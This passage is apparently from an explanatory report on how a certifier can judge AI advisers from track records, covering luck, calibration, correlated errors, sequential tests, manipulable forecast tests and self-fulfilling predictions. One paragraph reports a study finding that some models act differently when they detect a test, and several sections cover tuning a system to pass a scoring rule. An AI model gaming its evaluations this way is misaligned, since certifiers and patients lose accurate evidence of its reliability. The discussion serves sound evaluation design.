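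The same thing happens when real experts are present but rare, as they may be among fund managers. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 people can predict with 90% accuracy and the other 990 are guessing. On average, about seven of the experts and eleven of the guessers will get nine or more right, so more than half of the people with excellent records have no skill.

A certifier choosing among many candidates therefore needs a stricter standard than one testing a single candidate. One method divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the 5% becomes 0.005%, and a guesser would have to call 15 coin tosses in a row correctly to meet it. A simpler method is to pick the winners on one set of cases and judge them on another. Either way, the certifier has to know how many candidates there were. Private testing of the kind that Singh, Nan and colleagues found on Chatbot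 Arena does so much damage because it hides that number.

### Why calibration does not show expertise

The five-patient example split the Brier score into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. A larger example shows which of these reflects expertise. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients will need a new dose, and that three advisers give each patient a probability. The second and third advisers rate the same 200 patients as high-risk. Of those, 120 need a new dose, as do 80 of the other 800.

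| Adviser | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 20% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Careful | 60% for the 200, 10% for the 800 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Overconfident | 90% for the 200, 5% for the 800 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Resolution for the last two is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.04. The base-rate adviser, like the rival in the five-patient example, is perfectly calibrated just from looking up how often doses change. The overconfident adviser is badly calibrated but still scores better, because it distinguishes patients who are more likely to need a dose change from those who are less likely to. The certifier can also easily correct its overconfidence by using the record to tell doctors to read "90%" as 60% and "5%" as 10%. This kind of correction wouldn't help the base-rate adviser,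 because it gives every patient the same probability.

Chance also affects these components. In the five-patient example, the system's forecasts were all 80% or 20%, and its calibration error was 0.027. If those probabilities had been exactly right, chance alone would have produced an average calibration error of (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/5 = 0.064. The measured error was smaller than that, so it is no evidence that the system was miscalibrated. With 1,000 patients and the careful adviser's forecasts, the average error from chance alone is only 0.0003. Small samples inflate resolution in the same way, which makes advisers with short records look better than they are.

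### Errors that come together

All these calculations assume independent cases, but real cases often arrive in groups. If a system misreads one clinic's way of recording doses, it may get every patient there wrong. As a rough correction, statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between errors within it. For 1,000 renewals from 50 clinics, with 20 from each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8. The record is equivalent to about 208 independent cases, and if it contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4% instead of 0.3%.

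It is better to avoid the problem when collecting the cases. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) designs a test for an imaginary Ontario law firm that wants to use an AI system to draft research memos. The firm scores 200 requests on each of two subjects and takes only one request from each client's file.

Correlated errors also weaken the common safeguard of having a second system check the first. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that a tenth of all cases are hard, and that two systems each fail on a tenth of the hard cases and none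 of the easy ones. Each has an error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent across all cases, they would fail together on 1 case in 10,000. If their errors are independent only within the hard cases, they fail together on 1 in 1,000, even though neither has copied the other.

### Errors that matter more

An error rate counts a needless phone call and a fatal dose as one error each. A certifier can instead weight each kind of error and report the average loss, but rare, serious errors then dominate the uncertainty. Suppose trivial errors have a weight of 1 and serious errors a weight of 100, and a system has made 30 trivial errors and no serious ones in 1,000 renewals. Its average loss is 0.03 per renewal. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.3%, which would add 0.3 to the average loss, ten times the observed figure.

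Reynolds's law firm adds an absolute limit. If even one final memo cites an authority that nobody can find, the system fails for that type of request, however good the other memos are. As Reynolds notes, finding no such citation in 200 memos doesn't prove the rate is zero, and the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.5%. Choosing the limit and the weights is a value judgement, and a certifier should publish its choices because different ones could reverse the ranking of two systems.

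### Watching a record as it grows

A certifier with a live record will be tempted to check it every week and issue the certificate as soon as the result is good enough, but this invalidates the usual calculations. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a system that falls short of the standard, it has that chance at each check. The chance of at least one false pass is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. If the certifier never stops checking, a false pass is practically certain.

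The imaginary law firm could easily make this mistake. It will accept the system only if the upper bound on the share of defective memos is below 3%. In one of Reynolds's invented results, 2 of 200 memos are defective and the bound is 3.11%, so the result is unresolved and the firm may collect more cases. But if the firm kept adding memos and recalculating the same bound until it fell below 3%, it would give a poor system repeated chances to pass.

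Some tests stay valid no matter how often the certifier checks the results. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s. Suppose a certifier wants to certify advisers that are right 90% of the time and refuse those that are right 85% of the time or less. It starts with a score of 1, then multiplies the score by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, for every correct answer and by 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, for every error. Each multiplier is the probability of that result if the adviser is right 90% of the time, divided by its probability if the adviser is right 85% of the time. The certifier issues the certificate if the score ever reaches 20.

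If an adviser is right 85% of the time, its expected score after the next case always equals its current score, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The adviser therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever earning the certificate, even if the certifier checks the score after every case for years. An adviser that is right 90% of the time earns the certificate after about 280 cases on average, and one that makes no errors earns it after 53. The certifier must choose the two percentages and the target score before the first case, and the cases must still be independent.

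### From recorded cases to new ones

A long enough record can establish how reliable an adviser was on one kind of case, but not whether the next case will be of that kind. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in actual use. They also say that engineers had no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

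Reynolds calls this the problem of projectibility, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Goodman's puzzle, every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", which Goodman defined to cover green things examined before some future date and blue things examined after it. An emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue. Track records have the same ambiguity. If a system handled a thousand renewals correctly and every patient had a complete medical history, the record is equally consistent with the claim that the system is reliable on renewals and the claim that it is reliable only when the history is complete. A few dozen patients with gaps in their histories would help a lot in deciding between the two claims, while another thousand with complete histories would only narrow the confidence bound.

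Reynolds therefore treats projectibility as a property of a particular inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, not of a system or test in general. To make the inference explicit, an evaluator describes both sets of cases in five respects: what is being evaluated, which population the cases come from, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The inference needs separate evidence to cover any mismatch between the two descriptions.

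People often try to bridge a large gap between evidence and a conclusion in several small steps, with a study to support each one. Reynolds's main argument is that this can fail even if every study is sound. In one example, a first study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. A second finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in memos from a system that has to find its own texts. If that system's searches miss a controlling case for one request in five, a fifth of the reviewed memos could be defective even though both findings are true. The first study couldn't detect the missed cases because it supplied the texts, and the second counted only invented citations.

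The steps can also fail when the studies match in all five respects. Suppose reviewers check drafts from two systems on the same requests, and catch 90% of the defects overall. The numbers here are invented, but the mechanism is Reynolds's:

| System | Defects in drafts | Defects caught | Left, if reviewers caught 90% from each | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low benchmark score | 300 | 290 | 30 | 10 |
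| High benchmark score | 50 | 25 | 5 | 25 |

The weaker system mostly invents citations, which are easy to catch, while the stronger one mostly leaves out cases, and those omissions are hard to notice. Someone who combined the benchmark scores with the average catch rate would choose the stronger system, even though its final memos would have more defects. To combine the two results, an evaluator needs to know that reviewers are equally effective on both systems' drafts, which can't be learned from an average.

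One could object that this is obvious, since nobody thinks evidence about one thing is automatically evidence about another. Reynolds concedes that existing theories of test validity have room for the point, and offers a procedure for finding the gaps. The examples are constructed, so they show that such chains can break but not how often they do. Reynolds also cites a real case, in which vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of fabrications because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation of tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters found fabrications on more than 17% of queries.

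Reynolds often recommends skipping the chain and testing the system where people will use it. The imaginary firm does this with its own requests and lawyers. Under ordinary conditions, 1 of 200 reviewed memos on termination clauses is defective, so the firm can accept the system for those. With the same system and review procedure, 18 of 200 memos on notice periods are defective, so the firm must refuse it for those. The firm would not have learned either result from the benchmark.

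Such a test covers only the arrangement the firm tested, including the lawyers. Similarly, patients' outcomes in the first phase of the Utah pilot are evidence about the system and the authorising practitioner together. To learn how the system would do alone, a certifier would also need to score its recommendations as they stood before the practitioner saw them.

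## Whether an uninformed adviser can pass a test of its forecasts

The calculations of luck assume that an adviser isn't designed to pass the test. But a company seeking a certificate will usually know how the certifier scores forecasts, and it could build its system to score well rather than to be useful. Economists and statisticians have studied the extreme case, an adviser that has no information about the events and is designed only to pass, and found that it can pass many reasonable tests.

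Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example of a test that an uninformed adviser can pass. A tester compares the adviser's average forecast of rain with the share of days on which it rained, and passes the adviser if the two are close after many days. The adviser can pass without knowing anything about the weather by forecasting 100% when its past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% when they have been too high. Whether or not it rains the next day, the running total of its errors moves towards zero or stays the same.

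### Calibration without knowledge

A calibration test is harder to pass, because forecasts must match the observed frequency separately at each stated probability. An adviser that follows a fixed rule can't be sure of passing, because it might rain on exactly the days when the rule gives a chance below 50%. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 percentage points.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that an adviser that randomises can make its forecasts match the observed frequencies as closely as it likes, whatever the weather. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper, which first circulated in 1991, because the result "cannot be true".

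Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a very simple method. For each probability it might state, the adviser tracks a gap, which is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. If it has said 50% on four days and it rained on three of them, the gap is 3 − 2 = 1. The adviser then follows two rules:

- If any forecast has a gap of zero, use it. Unused forecasts have a gap of zero.
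- Otherwise, find two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive gap and the higher one a negative gap. Pick one at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of the gaps.

Such a pair always exists, because the gap for 0% can't be negative and the gap for 100% can't be positive. Here is a short invented run with only three possible forecasts. When several forecasts have a gap of zero, the adviser uses the lowest of them.

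| Day | Gaps for 0%, 50%, 100% | Forecast | Rain? | New gap for that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | yes | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | no | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1, −0.5, 0 | 100% | no | −1 |
| 4 | 1, −0.5, −1 | 0% (chance 1/3) or 50% (chance 2/3); draws 50% | yes | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0, −1 | 50% | yes | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1, 0.5, −1 | 50% (chance 2/3) or 100% (chance 1/3); draws 50% | no | 0 |

The average calibration error is the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs, divided by the number of days. It falls from 2.5/3 = 0.83 after three days to 2/6 = 0.33 after six. The method doesn't depend on lucky draws like those on days 4 and 6. On day 4, rain would shrink the gap for 50% and widen the one for 0%. The adviser sets the odds of drawing each forecast so that rain and no rain have the same expected effect on the gaps, apart from a remainder that averages out. This shared effect is small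 if neighbouring forecasts are close together. With forecasts in steps of 10 points, a slight variant of the method eventually brings the average error down to 5 points.

The adviser never learns anything about tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart call this method "backcasting" because each forecast makes up for errors in the past record. Backcasting is hard to spot from the forecasts alone. Foster (1999) points out in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* that randomising between neighbouring forecasts hides only the last digit.

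The guarantee requires many forecasts. Hart shows that 1,000 are enough for an expected error of at most 10 points, and a million for 1 point. In his proof, the total error over T forecasts grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) improves on that rate.

The guarantee can also fail if people see the forecast before they act. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) considers someone who makes the event happen only when the announced forecast is below 50%. Randomising doesn't help, because this person sees the randomly chosen forecast before acting. This matters for advisory roles, where a doctor, for example, may read a forecast that a patient's dose will change before deciding whether to change it. But Foster and Hart show that if the test blends nearby forecasts smoothly,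 an adviser can pass without randomising, even when people react to its forecasts.

### Why the result extends to other tests

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who picks the weather to make the forecaster fail the test. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, it would know each day's chance of rain and could announce it to the nearest 10%. On days when it said 70%, the true chance would be between 65% and 75%, and over enough days luck would move the share of rainy days at most about 5 points outside that range. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that keeps the share of rainy days within about 10 points of the forecast.

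John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that one randomised strategy does as well against every rainmaker. Usually, having a good strategy against each rainmaker doesn't imply that a single strategy is good against all of them, just as every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of every child. The inference is valid here because both sides have finitely many strategies and can randomise among them.

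The same argument applies to tests other than calibration. Suppose a true expert, meaning a forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy, passes a test whatever that strategy is. Then some forecasting strategy passes against each of the rainmaker's strategies, and by the minimax theorem again, a single forecasting strategy passes against all of them. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) used this reasoning to show that an adviser can pass any test that true experts pass, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

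Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result in 2008 to tests with no limit on the amount of data. They make three main assumptions:

- The test is very likely to pass an adviser who states the true probabilities, whatever those are.
- The verdict depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts the adviser made along the way.
- The adviser knows the test in advance and can randomise.

If the test passes true experts at least 95% of the time, an adviser who knows nothing can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 95%. Shmaya proved a similar result for Borel tests, a mathematical class that includes practically any test of period-by-period forecasts that someone would write down.

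Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) show in *A nonmanipulable test* that choosing the test by lottery doesn't help if the adviser knows the odds. They add that no adviser can manipulate every such test at once, so keeping the test secret might help. A certifier could keep its scoring rule fixed and hidden by depositing it with a third party before the first forecast and publishing it afterwards. It would then need a new rule for each later applicant, because the old one would be public.

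### Ways out and what they cost

A certifier can avoid the impossibility results by dropping one of their assumptions, for example by testing advisers against each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative testing of experts*, show that a simple test can identify which of two advisers is informed, provided that one of them is. The certifier multiplies the probabilities each adviser gave to what happened and compares the two products. If one adviser knows the true probabilities, the rival's product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the informed adviser's, for the same reason as in Wald's test. If the rival's forecasts are often far from the true probabilities, its product falls steadily behind.

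*Testing multiple forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) describes a test that compares two advisers by sorting the days according to both of their forecasts. On days when one says 70% and the other says 40%, at most one of them can be calibrated. A true expert passes this test whatever the other adviser does, while a false expert fails in most possible worlds, in a technical sense of "most".

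Comparing advisers has a serious weakness if none of them is informed, because the better of two ignorant advisers may still be useless. It can also reward copying. *Calibeating* (2022) describes how a forecaster can beat another's Brier score by the other's full calibration error. The overconfident adviser in the example of 1,000 patients scored 0.14, of which 0.02 was calibration error. A copyist who saw each of that adviser's forecasts before making its own, and corrected them using the adviser's track record, could score 0.12 in the long run without knowing any medicine. This is another reason to collect each adviser's forecasts before it sees the others'.

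A certifier could also restrict what an adviser may claim about how outcomes arise. Suppose everyone knows that it rains independently each day with the same chance, either 30% or 70%. An adviser must say which, and after a few hundred days the certifier can easily tell whether it was right. But an adviser in such a setting would mainly save the certifier time, because the certifier could also have worked out the answer from the data. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) finds a close connection between the settings in which a tester can discredit strategic experts and those in which ordinary Bayesian learning leads to accurate opinions.

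Weaker restrictions on the allowed theories require more data. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) allows only theories in which the order of outcomes doesn't affect their probability, which rules out trends and seasons. It constructs a test that an uninformed adviser can't be sure of passing, but the test needs an infinite run of data. With finite data, the adviser can again manipulate any such test.

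Another approach is to require the adviser to state a whole theory in advance, including forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 test uses these extra forecasts. A true theory passes with probability one, and an uninformed adviser is certain to fail on some sequences of outcomes, however it randomises its choice of theory. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that such an adviser is likely to fail, and they don't recommend the test for use.

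Limits on computing power also offer some protection. The impossibility results show that a winning strategy exists, but finding it may be too hard. Olszewski and Sandroni cite a test by Fortnow and Vohra that is computationally demanding to manipulate. In a simple illustration of how such a test could work, the outcomes first spell out a huge number and then its two prime factors. The test fails any adviser who gave those factors a negligible probability. A true expert rarely fails, because events it considers that unlikely rarely happen. An uninformed adviser would have to factor the number, which can be impractical even though anyone can check the answer by multiplication. Ordinary advisory work doesn't include such puzzles, so it is unclear how a certifier would use the idea.

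The most practical option is to accept that the test will reject some true experts. If a certifier requires a Brier score below 0.20, an expert on fair coin tosses would fail, because they would say 50% every time and score 0.25. An uninformed adviser could no longer guarantee a pass, because nobody can expect to score below 0.25 on coin tosses. Rejecting such experts does little harm when certifying advisers, since a doctor gains little from an adviser who correctly says that a question is a toss-up. But a fixed threshold is too easy to meet when the event is rare, so the certifier should require an adviser to score better than a constant forecast of the base rate by a stated margin. This rewards resolution, the ability to tell more likely cases from less likely ones, which the calibration method doesn't provide.

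### Getting advisers to reveal what they know

A test can also affect who applies. In an example based on Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 contract, a client pays an adviser £10 for its forecasts and fines it £100 if it fails a test that true experts pass 95% of the time. An informed adviser expects to gain £5. An uninformed adviser who can manipulate the test and pass 94% of the time expects to gain £4, so it signs too. If it can't manipulate the test, its expected loss could be up to £90, so it stays away if it judges the contract by the worst case but might still sign if it is more optimistic.

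Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) found that contracts based on verifying a theory can't separate informed from uninformed experts, but that some contracts based on refuting one can. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that a contract can more easily attract every informed expert and no charlatans when experts have the chance to gather more information, because that chance raises an expert's payoff in the cases where the expert would be most reluctant to sign.

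Certifiers often can't fine a forecaster. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) studies a principal who can only hire or reject one, as when a newspaper chooses an election forecaster. The forecaster receives private information as the election approaches and may misreport it to look more skilled. In their model, the best rule without a lottery scores one forecast, made at a well-chosen time, rather than every forecast in the campaign. If the date is too early, even good forecasters know little, and if it is too late, poor ones know about as much as good ones. The model covers a single event, but the idea carries over to a system that updates its forecast for each patient every week. A certifier could decide in advance which week's forecast to score, and score only that one.

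A certifier may not need to identify experts. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* observes that studies of expert testing don't specify what anyone gains from learning whether an expert is informed. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* cites work by Echenique and Shmaya that aims to protect the person acting on a forecast from harm, whether or not the forecaster is informed. The corresponding test for a renewal system is whether patients do at least as well when doctors follow its advice as they did before.

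### How reputation changes a success rate

Most of these models treat outcomes as independent of who gave the advice. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Dynamic Delegation with Reputation Feedback*, drop that assumption. In their model, an expert repeatedly recommends either a risky course, such as surgery, or a safe one. A different person carries out each recommendation and works harder if the expert has a better reputation. The risky course succeeds only if it was the right choice and the effort pays off. Everyone sees the result and revises their opinion of the expert.

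Trusted experts' risky recommendations succeed more often because more effort goes into carrying them out. These experts may also recommend surgery less often, because their failures are more revealing. Suppose that a competent expert's recommendations to operate are right 80% of the time and a weaker expert's 60%, and that effort is the chance that an operation succeeds when the recommendation is right. With an effort of 0.3, the competent expert fails 76% of the time and the weaker one 82%, so a failure is only weak evidence of which kind of expert gave the advice. With an effort of 0.9, the failure rates are 28% and 46%, so a failure is much stronger evidence that the expert is the weaker one. A success is equally informative at both levels of effort, since it is a third more likely with the competent expert.

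An expert with a high reputation has more to lose from a failure and waits for stronger evidence before recommending surgery. This result holds only if failures are at least as revealing as successes and each gain in reputation is worth at least as much to the expert as the one before.

Together, the two effects can make a raw success rate misleading. Suppose two experts with identical judgement each see 100 patients, 50 with strong evidence for surgery and 50 with moderate evidence. Surgery is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. The newcomer recommends surgery for all 100 patients and has a success rate of 80%. The established expert recommends it only where the evidence is strong and has a success rate of 90%.

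| Expert | Operations | Surgery was right | Effort | Success rate | Successful operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 48% | 48 |
| Established | 50 | 90% | 0.9 | 81% | about 40 |

The established expert looks far better, although fewer patients benefit. With an effort of 0.9, the newcomer's rate would have been 72%, so other people's work accounts for 24 of the 33 percentage points between them. The other 9 come from selection, much as surgeons can improve their figures by avoiding risky patients. The established expert's success rate leaves out the 35 patients with moderate evidence for whom surgery was right.

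Lukyanov and Vlasova don't test the model on data, though they cite evidence that patients follow treatment more closely when they trust their clinician. They suggest measuring effort through signs such as medication refills and attendance at therapy.

This can matter even if an AI system doesn't care about its reputation, because its developer can protect a good record by raising the threshold at which the system recommends anything risky. A certificate could also make doctors and patients follow the advice more carefully, so the success rate would rise after certification even if the system stayed the same. A certifier should therefore report how often the system recommends the risky option as well as how often that option succeeds. In a trial, the certifier could also hide which adviser made each recommendation.

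### Developers who know the scoring rule

The impossibility results apply most directly to a certifier that sees only a stream of forecasts and outcomes. A certifier with a copy of an AI system can also swap two patients' files and run the system again. If the system chooses its forecasts only to offset errors in its past record, they will stay the same, because they don't depend on the files. The certifier can also run the copy on histories that never happened and record its forecasts, which is close to obtaining the whole theory that Olszewski and Sandroni's test requires. A human adviser could not answer so many hypothetical questions consistently.

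The certifier can also collect every forecast before revealing any outcomes. An uninformed adviser then can't guarantee calibration, because its forecasts would have to be near 100% in case every event happened and near 0% in case none did. But a true expert could sometimes fail this test too. If a drug shortage might force doctors to change every patient's dose or none, an expert who gave each patient a 50% chance of a change would look badly calibrated either way. The method works best when the cases are largely independent.

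The more realistic worry is a system with modest knowledge whose developer has tuned it to pass the test. Foster and Hart remark that calibration is so easy to achieve that nobody should be surprised to find it in well-known forecasters, and the same applies to AI systems. Tuning a system to lower its Brier score is less of a problem, because correcting calibration can improve the score on new cases only so far. After that, the system has to get better at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

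A test score predicts how a system will perform in use only if the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that some models behave differently when they detect a test. A certifier can reduce this risk by waiting until the system has given its advice in ordinary use, then scoring a random sample of that advice.

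## Feedback conditions that make a record informative

To score advice given in ordinary use, a certifier has to find out what happened afterwards. That takes a day for a rain forecast, but it could take thirty years for advice on pension reform, and economists might still disagree about the result. Psychologists have studied how such differences affect human experts, who are very good in some fields and hardly better than beginners in others.

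### Where experts do well and badly

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, concluded that competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge and skills. He was trying to explain why decision researchers found experts prone to error while cognitive scientists found them better than novices at nearly everything. He thought both groups were right about the fields they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive scientists at static ones, such as physics.

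*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) summarises his evidence, which was a review of earlier studies. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others. Experts tended to do well where outcomes were predictable, experience was plentiful and feedback was good. But these fields differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which of these features matters most.

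The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" from "wicked" learning environments. As the blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarizes it, a kind environment provides accurate and reliable feedback, as weather forecasting does, and a wicked one provides biased feedback or none. Hogarth's best-known wicked case is an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. This is an anecdote rather than a measured comparison, but it matters for certification because anyone who scored the physician's forecasts against outcomes would have found an excellent record.

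Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain regular cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

Their article draws on research from both traditions. Researchers in Klein's tradition found that nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, and interviewers identified the cues the nurses used. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would succeed, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. From cases like this, Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign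 of accuracy.

The two conditions don't guarantee skill. Baseball scouts had plenty of opportunity to learn but still paid too much attention to players' looks. It can also be hard to know whether a field has regular cues before seeing experts' track records in it. Kahneman and Klein, for example, consider long-term political forecasting impossible partly because the experts in Philip Tetlock's studies did poorly at it.

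### Having skill and being able to show it

This research is mostly about whether someone could have acquired a skill. A certifier also needs to know whether an outsider could detect that skill, and the answers to the two questions can differ.

Monthly share tips are easy to score because prices are public. Kahneman and Klein think that public information is nearly useless for predicting individual shares, because the price already reflects it. A long record of tips would therefore usually show a lack of skill, which is still informative because a certifier can use it to refuse the certificate.

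An AI system might learn from the outcomes of millions of patients treated elsewhere, then work in a clinic that never follows up its own patients. The system could be highly skilled without the clinic having any evidence of it. AI systems may also acquire skill where people can't. Kahneman and Klein note that statistical formulas outperform people in fields with weak cues, because they are better at finding those cues and use them consistently.

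But skill acquired in one setting may not work in another. In a later paper, quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they apply it. They call an environment kind when the two match closely. Some of the neonatal nurses' cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A system trained on textbooks and adult patients could therefore be confidently wrong about newborns, and only outcomes from newborns would expose the error.

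### Prompt, frequent and unambiguous outcomes

When outcomes arrive quickly, a certifier can judge an adviser while people are still using it. If a developer replaces its system every six months, each version will be retired before the certifier can score any of its one-year forecasts. The certifier could instead score an earlier sign, such as blood pressure rather than strokes, but it would then need separate evidence that advice which lowers blood pressure also prevents strokes.

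Slow outcomes can also distort a record that looks complete. Kahneman and Klein observe that financial analysts, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones, so a record of their scored judgements would consist mainly of short-term ones. The same would be true of an AI adviser's record, so a certificate should report short-term and long-term results separately.

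Outcomes must also be frequent. Under the sequential test described earlier, even an adviser that made no errors needed 53 cases to earn a certificate. An adviser that forecasts only the winners of American presidential elections would need more than 200 years to reach that number. A field with frequent outcomes may still include rare tasks. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, but this difference would not be visible in a record made up mostly of ordinary days.

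An outcome is unambiguous if people with different interests would record it the same way. A blood test for heart damage comes close. But *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that many labels in medical data come from experts' opinions or from substitutes, such as using the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care she needed. A patient who needs treatment but can't get it costs very little, so a system that rates her as healthy would score well because the label contains the same mistake.

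Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal biased labels. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, records alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from such bias. The paper suggests a dedicated experiment or, in some cases, a comparison with other health outcomes. For example, a certifier could have specialists re-examine a random sample of patients without seeing the system's forecasts.

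### When advice changes the outcome

The typhoid physician's record was misleading because his forecasts caused the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical framework for "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

For example, suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers with a higher forecast risk, which makes the loans harder to repay. Each borrower's chance of default is 10% plus half of the forecast. If the system forecasts 10%, 15% of borrowers default. The developer retrains the system on the new data, so it forecasts 15%, and 17.5% default. After more rounds of retraining, the forecast and the default rate settle at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, because the forecasts are calibrated against the outcomes that result from acting on them. A certifier would find nothing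 wrong, although the default rate is twice what it would have been with a forecast of zero.

The Brier score also stops rewarding honesty here. At the stable point, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the system forecast 0% for everyone, only 10% would default and the score would be 0.10, which is better. The usual proof that honest forecasts get the best expected score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a system can improve its score, learning to predict better and steering people towards outcomes that match its predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point arrive at the predictor with the worst expected score. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts that shape events can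 even be practically impossible to distinguish from the true outcomes. The statistical tests discussed earlier would therefore not detect such forecasts.

In medicine, this can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats the wrong patients.

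In a version of the same case with invented numbers, there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months if treated and 20 if untreated. The hospital used to treat everyone, so the model forecasts a 60% chance of survival for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. The hospital then stops treating anyone with a forecast below 50%.

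| | Everyone treated | Doctors follow the model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Both the AUC and the Brier score improve, although twenty more patients have died. Their deaths look like evidence for the model because it had forecast a poor outlook for them. The only warning sign is that the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% survived. If the developer retrains the model to correct this error, the warning sign disappears, but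 these patients still go without treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it can't have helped them make better decisions. Either they treated the same patients as before, or the change in treatment made no difference. The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one.

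A helpful model can also appear to get worse. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves the risk, which prevents 15 heart attacks. The two groups' heart attack rates are now closer, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A certifier that looked only at accuracy might withdraw the certificate.

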